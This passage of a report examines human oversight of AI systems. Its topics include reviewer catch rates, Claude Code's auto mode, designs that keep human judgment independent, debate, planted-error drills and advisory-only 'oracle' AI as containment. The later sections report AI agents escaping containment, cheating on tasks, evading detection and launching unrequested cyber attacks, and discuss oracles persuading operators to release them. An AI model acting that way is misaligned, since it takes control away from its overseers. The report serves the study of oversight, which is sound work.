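The Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* also quotes the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello on "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

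Utah has since allowed AI to do more, though with a different product. On 5 October Nolla Health began offering initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Physicians approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, review them weekly afterwards for the next 400, and then spot-check at least 10 per cent each month. HealthDay reports that every prescription will still carry a clinician's name, even though no person writes it. A patient seeing that name might reasonably assume the clinician made the decision.

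### Coding assistants

Software developers have given up approving AI actions faster than doctors have. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, at first required the user to approve every file change and command by default. Anthropic then introduced an optional "auto mode", in which the AI decides which actions to permit and other safeguards monitor what it does. In August 2026, auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans.

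Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading them. Anthropic also showed testers a disguised dangerous command to measure how often they caught it. They did so in 143 of 1,053 attempts (13.6 per cent), while the automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent, according to Hyrax, a software company. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

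These figures are strong evidence against that form of review. If people and the classifier made mistakes independently, also requiring a person's approval would raise the catch rate only from 89 to about 90.5 per cent. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. The classifier also missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and an attacker who found a command it always missed could use that command repeatedly.

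Many users had loosened control before the default changed. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that new users let the assistant run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reports. Among users with 750 or more sessions, the share was over 40 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal summary of the study. Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, about 9 per cent of the time compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action ("in the loop") to monitoring the assistant and intervening when needed ("on the loop").

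Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame much of the problem on the design of these systems. Users who must approve one request after another stop paying attention, and those who rely on the assistant for a long time may lose the skills they need to judge its work. If so, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent reflects how badly people perform when software constantly interrupts them more than how well they could perform with a better design. Users did reject 39 per cent of the assistant's plans, according to Hyrax, but they may have rejected some because they changed their minds, not because they found a mistake.

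### Why improvement favours removing the reviewer

The same pressure applies in all these cases. As a system improves, its reviewer's false overrides come to outweigh the errors caught. By the earlier formula for joint error, that happens once the system's error rate falls below

*f* ÷ (*c* + *f*)

where *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. For the reviewer in the earlier example, with rates of 40 and 2 per cent, the threshold is about 4.8 per cent. Similar reasoning supports giving low-scored mammograms a single reader.

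The threshold also rises as the reviewer gets worse. If long reliance on the system cuts this reviewer's catch rate to 10 per cent, the threshold becomes 16.7 per cent, so a system that hasn't improved can seem to perform better without the reviewer. An organisation that gives its reviewers too little time can therefore produce the evidence for removing them. Before concluding that they should be removed, it should find out how they perform with enough time and information.

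### When the argument is sound

A system's high average performance is a good reason to remove human discretion when the task is narrow, feedback is frequent and engineers know how the system fails, but a poor one when the important mistakes are rare, go unnoticed or cannot be undone. The judgements below are rough.

| Use | Narrow task? | Frequent feedback? | Known failure modes? | Result of a wrong automatic action |
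|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Yes | Yes, from recorded encounters | Mostly | Usually a needless climb or descent |
| Ground-collision avoidance | Yes | Yes, from tests and flights | Mostly | Usually a needless pull-up |
| Data-centre cooling | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Mostly | Wasted energy or overheated servers |
| Prescription renewal | Fairly | Slow and incomplete | Partly | Usually mild, occasionally severe |
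| Coding assistants | No | Quick for broken code, poor for hidden damage | Partly | Anything from a reversible edit to lost or leaked data |
| Nuclear retaliation | No | None from real attacks | Only some | Mass death, with no way to undo it |

Collisions are rare too, yet TCAS still passes, because engineers can test it on a large number of simulated and recorded encounters and because acting needlessly costs so little. Let *W* be the harm from acting when there is no danger and *M* the harm from failing to act when there is. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above

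*W* ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If a collision is a million times as bad as a needless climb, a pilot should climb even when the chance of a collision is only about one in a million. The case for automatic action is stronger when time is short, because waiting for a person could be fatal and a needless climb does little harm.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down when a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was about to stall. The crews of two flights, in 2018 and 2019, failed to regain control, and 346 people died. The software's task was narrow, but Boeing had misjudged how the software could fail and had not told pilots enough about it.

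Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test a clinical use when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo. By that standard, nuclear retaliation is about the worst candidate for automatic action. Launching on a false alarm would be far worse than responding late to a real attack, especially if submarines would survive to retaliate, so by the same formula a leader must be very sure before launching.

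Some parts of nuclear warning are easier to test than others. Detecting a rocket launch is a fairly narrow task, and routine missile tests and space launches show whether the software gets it right. There is no comparable record for judging whether a launch is the start of a nuclear attack, or whether a country should respond with its own weapons. Every warning of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state so far has been false, so an officer who rejected all of them without looking would have the same perfect record as one who examined each carefully. An automatic system's average performance on these warnings therefore can't show whether it would recognise a real attack.

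## Designs meant to keep human judgment independent

To check an AI system's advice, a reviewer needs some way to form a view independently of the system. Designers have tried to provide this by changing when the reviewer sees the advice, what comes with it and who else looks at the case. Several of these designs make people reject more wrong advice, but often they make people reject more correct advice too, so average accuracy can stay the same.

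### Deciding first

In a decide-first design, users record their own answer, see the advice and then keep or change what they wrote. This is meant to prevent commission errors by giving users something to compare the advice with. Psychologists call this a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick acceptance. Checklists and short compulsory delays are other examples.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In one design, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the advice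 and an explanation immediately.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because participants also used good advice less. If a quarter of the advice was wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on questions with correct advice fell from about 72 to 67 per cent.

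The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that having people decide before they see the AI's advice works better than a simple delay. Participants tended to perform worst when the advice was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted most, so an employer who let staff choose would probably end up with a less protective design.

Professionals have shown a similar trade-off. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, those who diagnosed first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and less often when it was right (94 against 96).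 With so few radiologists, these gaps are only suggestive.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so deciding first added no time. But the radiologists who decided first changed their diagnosis in only 5 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. The design had reduced over-reliance partly by making radiologists less likely to reconsider their first diagnosis.

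Whether doctors decided before or after consulting the AI made little difference to overall scores in a larger trial with a language model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85 per cent and those who decided first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so the trial can't show which order helps people catch mistakes.

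Doctors who made their decisions before consulting the AI then pasted their answers into the chat. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of 29 such cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. When the model had not seen a doctor's answers, its list contained all three of the diagnoses that a doctor had given for the same case only 3 per cent of the time. The design protected the doctor's independence, but the AI's agreement was poor confirmation because its analysis was not independent of the doctor's. A hospital could avoid this by having the software store the AI's answer before the doctor enters one.

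Forcing designs can also fail outright. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had likewise found larger average benefits for people who do enjoy it.

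These were all experiments, and none followed people through months of routine work. A reviewer who knows that advice is coming can enter a careless first guess, much as the British mammography readers seem to have relied on the software's marks despite instructions to search first.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations are meant to let users find the flaw in a bad recommendation, and the FDA's disclosure criteria have the same aim. But Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and never examine its content.

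Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used explanations that took as much effort to check as doing the task itself. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they reported five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI that was right 80 per cent of the time suggested an exit, and for some participants it also highlighted the route.

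In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit the AI suggested. It reduced this over-reliance in the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, where following a coloured line is quicker than solving the maze unaided. The same route written out as "left, up, right" was harder to check and helped less. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

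Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route visibly crossed a wall. A language model's explanation of a wrong diagnosis may have no visible fault, or may cite a real study that doesn't apply. In the dermatology study described earlier, doctors who thought a cited source supported the model's wrong answer usually abandoned their own right one. A dose recommendation that displays the patient's weight and the formula is more like the highlighted route, because a nurse can redo the calculation in seconds, while three paragraphs of argument for a diagnosis may take as long to assess as the case itself.

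A reviewer may defer to an AI to save effort, even knowing that the AI is less accurate. Suppose the reviewer is right 85 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. Reviewing 100 cases independently, instead of accepting the AI's answers, prevents five mistakes. If each case takes ten minutes, that is 200 minutes per mistake prevented, which a busy reviewer may not think worthwhile. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) formalizes this reasoning and proposes a bonus for independent decisions. The bonus would need careful design, since staff could earn it by ignoring good advice.

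### Stated confidence and withheld advice

Some systems display a confidence level so that users can reserve their scepticism for doubtful cases. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, displaying the AI's confidence whenever it was low did no better than showing an explanation alone.

How software displays its confidence may matter more than the confidence score itself. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, the software showed its confidence in every finding and added a red triangle at 60 per cent or above. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20 per cent of the findings that scored 55 to 59, but 48 per cent of those that scored 60 to 65. A few points of extra confidence hardly justify that jump, so the triangle probably caused much of it. Among radiologists who decided before seeing the output, the jump was smaller, from 25 to 40 per cent.

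Stated confidence also has to be accurate, because a high confidence score on a wrong answer is worse than no score. Ibrahim and colleagues note that current language models can't reliably express uncertainty, and that their uncertainty is harder to compute than that of older predictive systems.

A stricter design withholds advice when the system is unsure and leaves the person to decide alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the system withholds the 200 it is least sure of, which include 30 of the errors. The error rate in the advice users see falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and users get some practice deciding without advice in the other 200 cases.

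But the withheld advice would still have been right 85 per cent of the time. A doctor who is right on 80 per cent of those cases would make 40 mistakes, compared with 30 if the hospital had followed the system. Withholding advice improves accuracy only if people decide better alone than with doubtful help. It also leaves the 20 errors the system made when it was confident, and users may assume that any advice they do see is guaranteed to be right. Whether the benefits outweigh these problems in routine use is an open question.

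### Second readers and two-person rules

In blind double reading, two readers judge the same case without seeing each other's answers, and a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements. It is meant to catch mistakes that one careful reader would make and another wouldn't. If each reader catches 60 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent.

When both readers see the same AI output, their misses are usually correlated. Suppose half of the AI's errors are obvious and every reader catches them, while the other half are persuasive and each reader catches only 20 per cent of them. Each reader then catches 60 per cent of all errors. Together they catch all the obvious errors but only 36 per cent of the persuasive ones, or 68 per cent overall.

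The error rates in the mammography experiment covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* imply that two of the most experienced radiologists, shown the same wrong AI suggestion, would both choose the wrong category in about 30 per cent of cases, even if their errors were independent. For two of the least experienced, the figure would be about 64 per cent.

At least one reader should judge the case before seeing any AI output, as both did in Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study. Blind double reading has long been routine in some European screening programmes, so it is clearly practical. The screening trials did not measure how many of an AI's errors blind reading catches.

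A two-person rule requires two people to authorise an action together. US missile crews follow one for launching nuclear weapons. The rule guards well against one malicious, confused or careless person but poorly against a false belief that both people share, since each may confirm that an order is genuine without any means of judging the warning that led to it. The EU AI Act's rule for remote identification is better in this respect because it requires two people to verify a match separately, although both may be looking at the same photographs.

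Letting either person refuse also raises the false override rate. If each wrongly refuses 2 per cent of good recommendations and their errors are independent, together they will block almost 4 per cent. That may be acceptable for a launch order but not for an urgent drug. Gaube and colleagues describe a division of labour in which an operator watches individual outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers look for patterns over weeks. This may achieve more than having two people make the same check, because each role sees evidence that the others lack.

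### Reasons, time and staff

When reviewers must give reasons only for overriding the AI, agreeing with it takes less work. Requiring reasons for accepting its advice as well removes that incentive, but there is little direct evidence that this helps reviewers catch more of the AI's errors. In the cockpit study of automation bias, the attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. Reviewers can also copy the AI's explanation and submit it as their own reason. A stricter version would require them, in at least a sample of cases, to give one fact that supports the decision and does not appear in the AI's output, but writing these notes takes time from other reviews.

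A minimum review time is meant to prevent hasty approval. The nearest experimental support is Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait, but their participants waited before they saw the advice and could use the time to think about the question. A lock on the "accept" button comes after the advice, and a reviewer can wait for it to end without thinking at all. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can overload users and make their work worse.

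Even a 30-second delay, repeated over 400 cases, takes up three hours and 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Without more staff, reviewers have less time for real checks. Limiting the number of cases per reviewer addresses the shortage of time directly, but it means paying more reviewers.

### A second AI that argues the opposite case

An opposed adviser gives the user the best case against the recommendation, which is meant to counter the tendency to stop looking once an answer seems plausible. Researchers studying how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have tested a version called debate, in which two advisers defend different answers and a person judges between them.

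In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had human judges answer questions about a text that only the advisers could read. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after consulting a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters, and human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from one AI.

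These results are encouraging for an advisory-only rule, because the judges did well without the advisers' knowledge. But in the first two studies, the answer was in a text that the debaters could quote. A debate about whether a radar track is a missile has no such text, and two copies of one model may share the same blind spot. Most advice from deployed systems is right, so an opponent that always objects will usually argue for the wrong answer and, if it is persuasive, increase under-use. The user must also read both sides, which makes the design too slow for the most urgent decisions.

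### Planted errors at the airport

The designs above try to improve a reviewer's judgement. Inserted test cases measure it, and airports have used them for years.

Airport security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons and bombs that almost never appear, and people become less likely to report a target when targets are rare. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe a remedy in which software projects a stored image of a gun or bomb onto the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The officer either reports it or lets it pass, and then learns that it was a test. This makes targets more common, gives officers feedback and produces a hit rate, equivalent to a catch rate.

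EU rules require officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. The average hit rate at the European airport in this study was 88 per cent. The airport can also count how many ordinary bags an officer flags for no reason, which gives the equivalent of a false override rate.

The tests are less reliable when the projected images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of these images. About 34 per cent had a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. If officers learn to recognise the inserted images, their hit rate will overstate how well they find real weapons.

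*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same method for AI advice. An organisation secretly inserts a mistake into the AI's output, blocks any harmful action and records whether the user notices. In the paper's example, about one in 1,000 emails an AI drafts for a doctor to send to patients would contain a planted medical error.

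They expect some side effects and recommend a debriefing after each drill, because staff may become anxious, turn to unmonitored AI tools or start rejecting good advice. Their paper outlines a trial with at least 150 medical students but reports no results. Airport practice shows that an organisation can run such drills at scale, but not that they improve the review of AI advice.

### How many planted errors a test needs

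The number of tests depends on how precise the answer must be. For an expected catch rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the usual approximation at 95 per cent confidence is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

Estimating a catch rate near 80 per cent to within 10 percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 61.4, or 62 planted errors after rounding up. The true rate would then probably lie between about 70 and 90 per cent. Halving the margin to five points requires about 246 planted errors.

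At one planted error per 1,000 emails, 62 errors require 62,000 emails. A doctor who sends 50 a day would need 1,240 working days, or more than five years. Thirty doctors together would need about two months, but their pooled result could hide one doctor who catches nothing. The formula also assumes that the planted errors are separate tests of the same ability, and 62 versions of one mistake would reveal little about whether a doctor catches other kinds.

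### When the real decision almost never comes

Airports can test screeners by hiding a false gun among thousands of real bags, but nuclear warning crews have no stream of real attacks in which to hide a false one. Hunter and colleagues also consider it too dangerous to mislead a nuclear command system in live operation, so they would run drills only in a dedicated training environment and make each drill long enough to test whether operators stay vigilant.

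Such exercises need to include convincing simulations of real attacks as well as false alarms, because otherwise a crew could pass by rejecting everything. Measuring both the catch rate and the false override rate to within about 10 percentage points could take 62 exercises of each kind. A crew that did two exercises a month would need more than five years, so a military would have to pool results from many crews. A president would need one false-alarm exercise roughly every three weeks for a four-year term to produce an equally precise estimate.

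Even then the figure would probably be too high, because people in an exercise know that a warning may be a test and that a wrong answer will kill nobody. A catch rate of 80 per cent would also be alarming in this setting. Exercises are worth holding because a government can use them to find crews and displays that perform badly, but they can't establish that a leader would almost always reject a false warning.

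### Matching designs to failures

The ratings below are judgements about how each design affects three separate problems. "Laboratory" includes simulations and written cases.

| Design | Over-reliance | Under-use | Lack of time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Often reduces it | Can worsen it | No help | Moderate in the laboratory, with failures, and not shown in service |
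| Delay before advice | May reduce it | Can worsen it | Worsens it | Limited, laboratory only |
| Explanations | Reduce it if checking is cheap, otherwise may worsen it | May help | Help if checking is cheap | Moderate, laboratory only |
| Stated confidence | Mixed | Mixed | May direct attention | Weak, especially for language models |
| Withholding unsure advice | Reduces it on withheld cases, may worsen it on the rest | Loses some good advice | May worsen it | Weak |
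| Blind double reading | Reduces it if one reader judges without the AI | Little effect | Needs more staff | Moderate for screening in service, unmeasured for AI errors |
| Two people who see the same output | Small effect | Can worsen it | Worsens it | Weak |
| Reasons for accepting and overriding | May reduce it | May help | Worsens it | Weak |
| Opposed AI adviser | May reduce it | Can worsen it | Worsens it | Moderate in the laboratory, not shown in service |
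| More staff, fewer cases each | Reduces it if staff use the time to check | May help | Helps, except with single urgent cases | Weak for catch rates |
| Planted errors with feedback | Measure it and may reduce it | Measure it only if tests include good advice | Take some time | Established in airport screening, untested for AI advice |

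## Keeping advanced AI advisory as a means of containment

Most of the designs above suit an adviser whose mistakes a careful expert could recognise. Some AI researchers have proposed an advisory-only rule for a harder case, a system that knows more than anyone available to check it. They call such a system an "oracle" if it only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), and Bostrom returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which operators confine the system so that it can affect the outside world only through its answers.

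Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a looser version in 2012, which he called "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. A far more capable system could likewise calculate which action best serves a stated aim, show its reasoning and stop there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that routes are unusually easy to check because drivers care about only a few consequences, mainly time and distance. A plan to cure a disease has countless consequences, and the software has to select which ones to show. Selecting well requires a good model of what people care about, and building that model was the problem tool AI was supposed to avoid.

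In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. An oracle mainly lacks the ability to act. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would also lack goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

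The proposal's latest development is a formal safety argument by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The training data would record "someone wrote X" separately from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would also never reward a prediction for what happens after people read it. The central result is an upper limit:

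probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective about equally well, before training selects among them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small, but they don't measure either. They also specify what the data-sorting step must achieve without supplying a finished method.

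The argument also covers only harms that require many coordinated false answers. It does not cover deliberate misuse or a single unintentional error, so one false missile warning could start a war without contradicting the theorem.

### What the absence of direct action removes

A system that can only answer can't do some of the things that people most fear from AI, but several routes to harm remain.

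| Danger | Does an answers-only limit remove it? |
|---|---|
| The system breaks into other computers or copies itself elsewhere | Yes, while the technical barriers hold |
| It spends money, sends messages or operates equipment unasked | Yes, while the technical barriers hold |
| It carries out a long plan faster than people can follow | Yes, because people must carry out each step |
| A person follows harmful advice | No |
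| An answer manipulates the person who reads it | No |
| The system fails to mention a danger | No |
| A user asks for help with a weapon or a fraud | No |
| Someone connects the answers to software that acts on them | No, and the limit then no longer exists |

The dangers in the first three rows have become more pressing. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection and launched cyber attacks that nobody had specified. Those agents had the means to run commands, which an oracle would lack if its operators withheld them rather than just instructing it not to act.

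The case in the last row can happen without any technical failure. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal gives the example of a user who repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal and has another program carry out each answer. The predictor has not changed, but the combined system is an agent. The proposal would use a second copy of the predictor to estimate the harm from each question or answer, and would block any whose estimated harm exceeds a set threshold. It adds that technical measures can't control these risks without laws and treaties.

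### Competition from systems that act

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that advisory systems would lose out to agents, partly because a company whose software acts at once will outpace a rival whose software waits for a person. The essay also argues that agents may give better answers, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on should learn more than one that only receives questions.

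The economic pressure to let AI act without human approval is real, and users of coding assistants have already moved away from approving each action. The pressure is weaker where acting faster gains little or where a wrong action would ruin the person who allowed it. Nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of their weapons despite strong military reasons to respond quickly, though a state that feared a rival had automated its response might still automate its own.

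Evidence on Branwen's point about ability is thinner. Bengio and colleagues argue that probability estimates are enough to design good experiments, so that scientific discovery doesn't need an agent. Nobody has shown this with a Scientist AI as capable as the leading agents. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice and think it may come too late, because leading systems advance so quickly and cost so much to match. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build it, started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

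The proposal's development partly supports Branwen. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organisation is now researching agentic extensions, and it promotes the predictor as a guardrail that would block harmful actions by other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a similar role in a larger architecture, where an agent might propose installing a software patch and the predictor would forecast the consequences.

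A guardrail of this kind could make agents considerably safer, but it isn't an advisory-only rule, because software reviews the agent's proposals and a person may never see them. Using one also means the predictor must again compete with the leading agents on capability, since the 2025 paper requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

### Persuasion by answers alone

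Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed, as a worst case, that a sufficiently capable oracle could talk its operators into releasing it, because nobody knew how easily its answers could manipulate people. Researchers have since measured how persuasive current systems are.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not learn whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

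The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
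|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years.

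The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims under the limit, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Participants largely could not tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

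This is strong evidence that a system can change people's minds through text alone, but it doesn't show that an oracle could talk a trained reviewer into a disastrous decision. The participants were online volunteers with little at stake and no duty to check anything. The AI's lead was smaller among those who knew more about the issue. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments measured how well the models can persuade people, not how often they try to do so unprompted.

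When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinions, but much less so about decisions people make while the AI's answer is still on the screen, such as whether to approve a drug or a strike.

An operator can at least impose a limit on length and speed. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed an extreme form of this limit years earlier, a "low-bandwidth" oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers known or strongly suspected to be safe. A system that can reply only "yes" or "no" has little room to argue, but it also can't give the reasons an expert would need to check its answer.

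### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even an honest answer can do harm by being believed. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, so that if the forecast probability is *q*, the true probability becomes

0.1 + 0.8*q*

If an AI system publishes its original forecast of a 10 per cent chance that the bank will fail, the true chance rises to 18 per cent. If it corrects the forecast to 18 per cent, the true chance rises to 24.4 per cent. The corrections end only when the forecast matches the chance of failure that results from publishing it, *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which gives *q* = 0.5. Publishing the only accurate forecast therefore raises the bank's chance of failure from 10 to 50 per cent.

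Training a system on the accuracy of its published forecasts could be worse still. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. A forecast of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. A forecast of 0 leaves the bank with a 10 per cent chance of failing and a forecast of 1 leaves it with a 90 per cent chance, so the average penalty is 0.1 for both. The scoring therefore favours extreme forecasts, but it gives the same score to a forecast that will probably save the bank as to one that will probably ruin it.

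Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring the system only on forecasts that nobody reads. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the forecast from everyone, and an automated judge scores it once the outcome is known. Otherwise, the system receives a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the forecast. The system therefore gains nothing by influencing readers, and its highest-scoring forecast is the one that would be right if nobody saw it, which for the bank is 10 per cent.

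They tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 once the network published a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

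The method removes the incentive to manipulate by predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast, so the forecast may be wrong once people do read it. For the bank, this tradeoff looks worthwhile, since publishing a forecast of 10 per cent leads to an 18 per cent chance of failure instead of 50 per cent. The method also suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can keep from coming true. A forecast that a dam will burst if nobody reads the forecast is useful because somebody reads it and repairs the dam.

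Its other limits are more restrictive:

- The system learns only from hidden forecasts. If operators hide one in 100, they must ask 100 questions for each lesson, and go without the answer whenever one is hidden. Few commanders would accept that for missile warnings.
- The outcome must be something an automated judge can measure without people or the system tampering with the result. To learn whether a treatment works, doctors must actually give the treatment in the cases where the answer stays hidden.
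- Operators who lose an answer must not put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise the first one's best forecast would take into account that people will read the second one's answer.

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper addresses the problem by leaving the choice of forecast to separate, auditable code. The predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast, and the code chooses among those that would come true. For the bank, the only such forecast is 50 per cent, so the useful choice is whether to publish it or publish nothing. Publishing nothing keeps the risk at 10 per cent, but if depositors know that the system withholds alarming forecasts, silence may frighten them too.

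### What carries over from medicine, aviation and defence

The findings about people should carry over to more capable AI. A more capable adviser won't give an overloaded reviewer more time. Staff who stop practising will still lose skill, and if the AI fails to give a warning, reviewers will still have no advice to reject. Physical limits, such as a plant network that the AI can't reach, also work the same way regardless of how the AI produces its advice.

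Experience in those fields is a weaker guide to an advanced AI's advice. Their systems' errors are mostly accidental, and experts can in principle recognise them. For example, a pathologist can examine the tissue, and investigators can replay the radar tracks. An AI more capable than its reviewers may give a wrong answer that nobody can identify as wrong, even with unlimited time.

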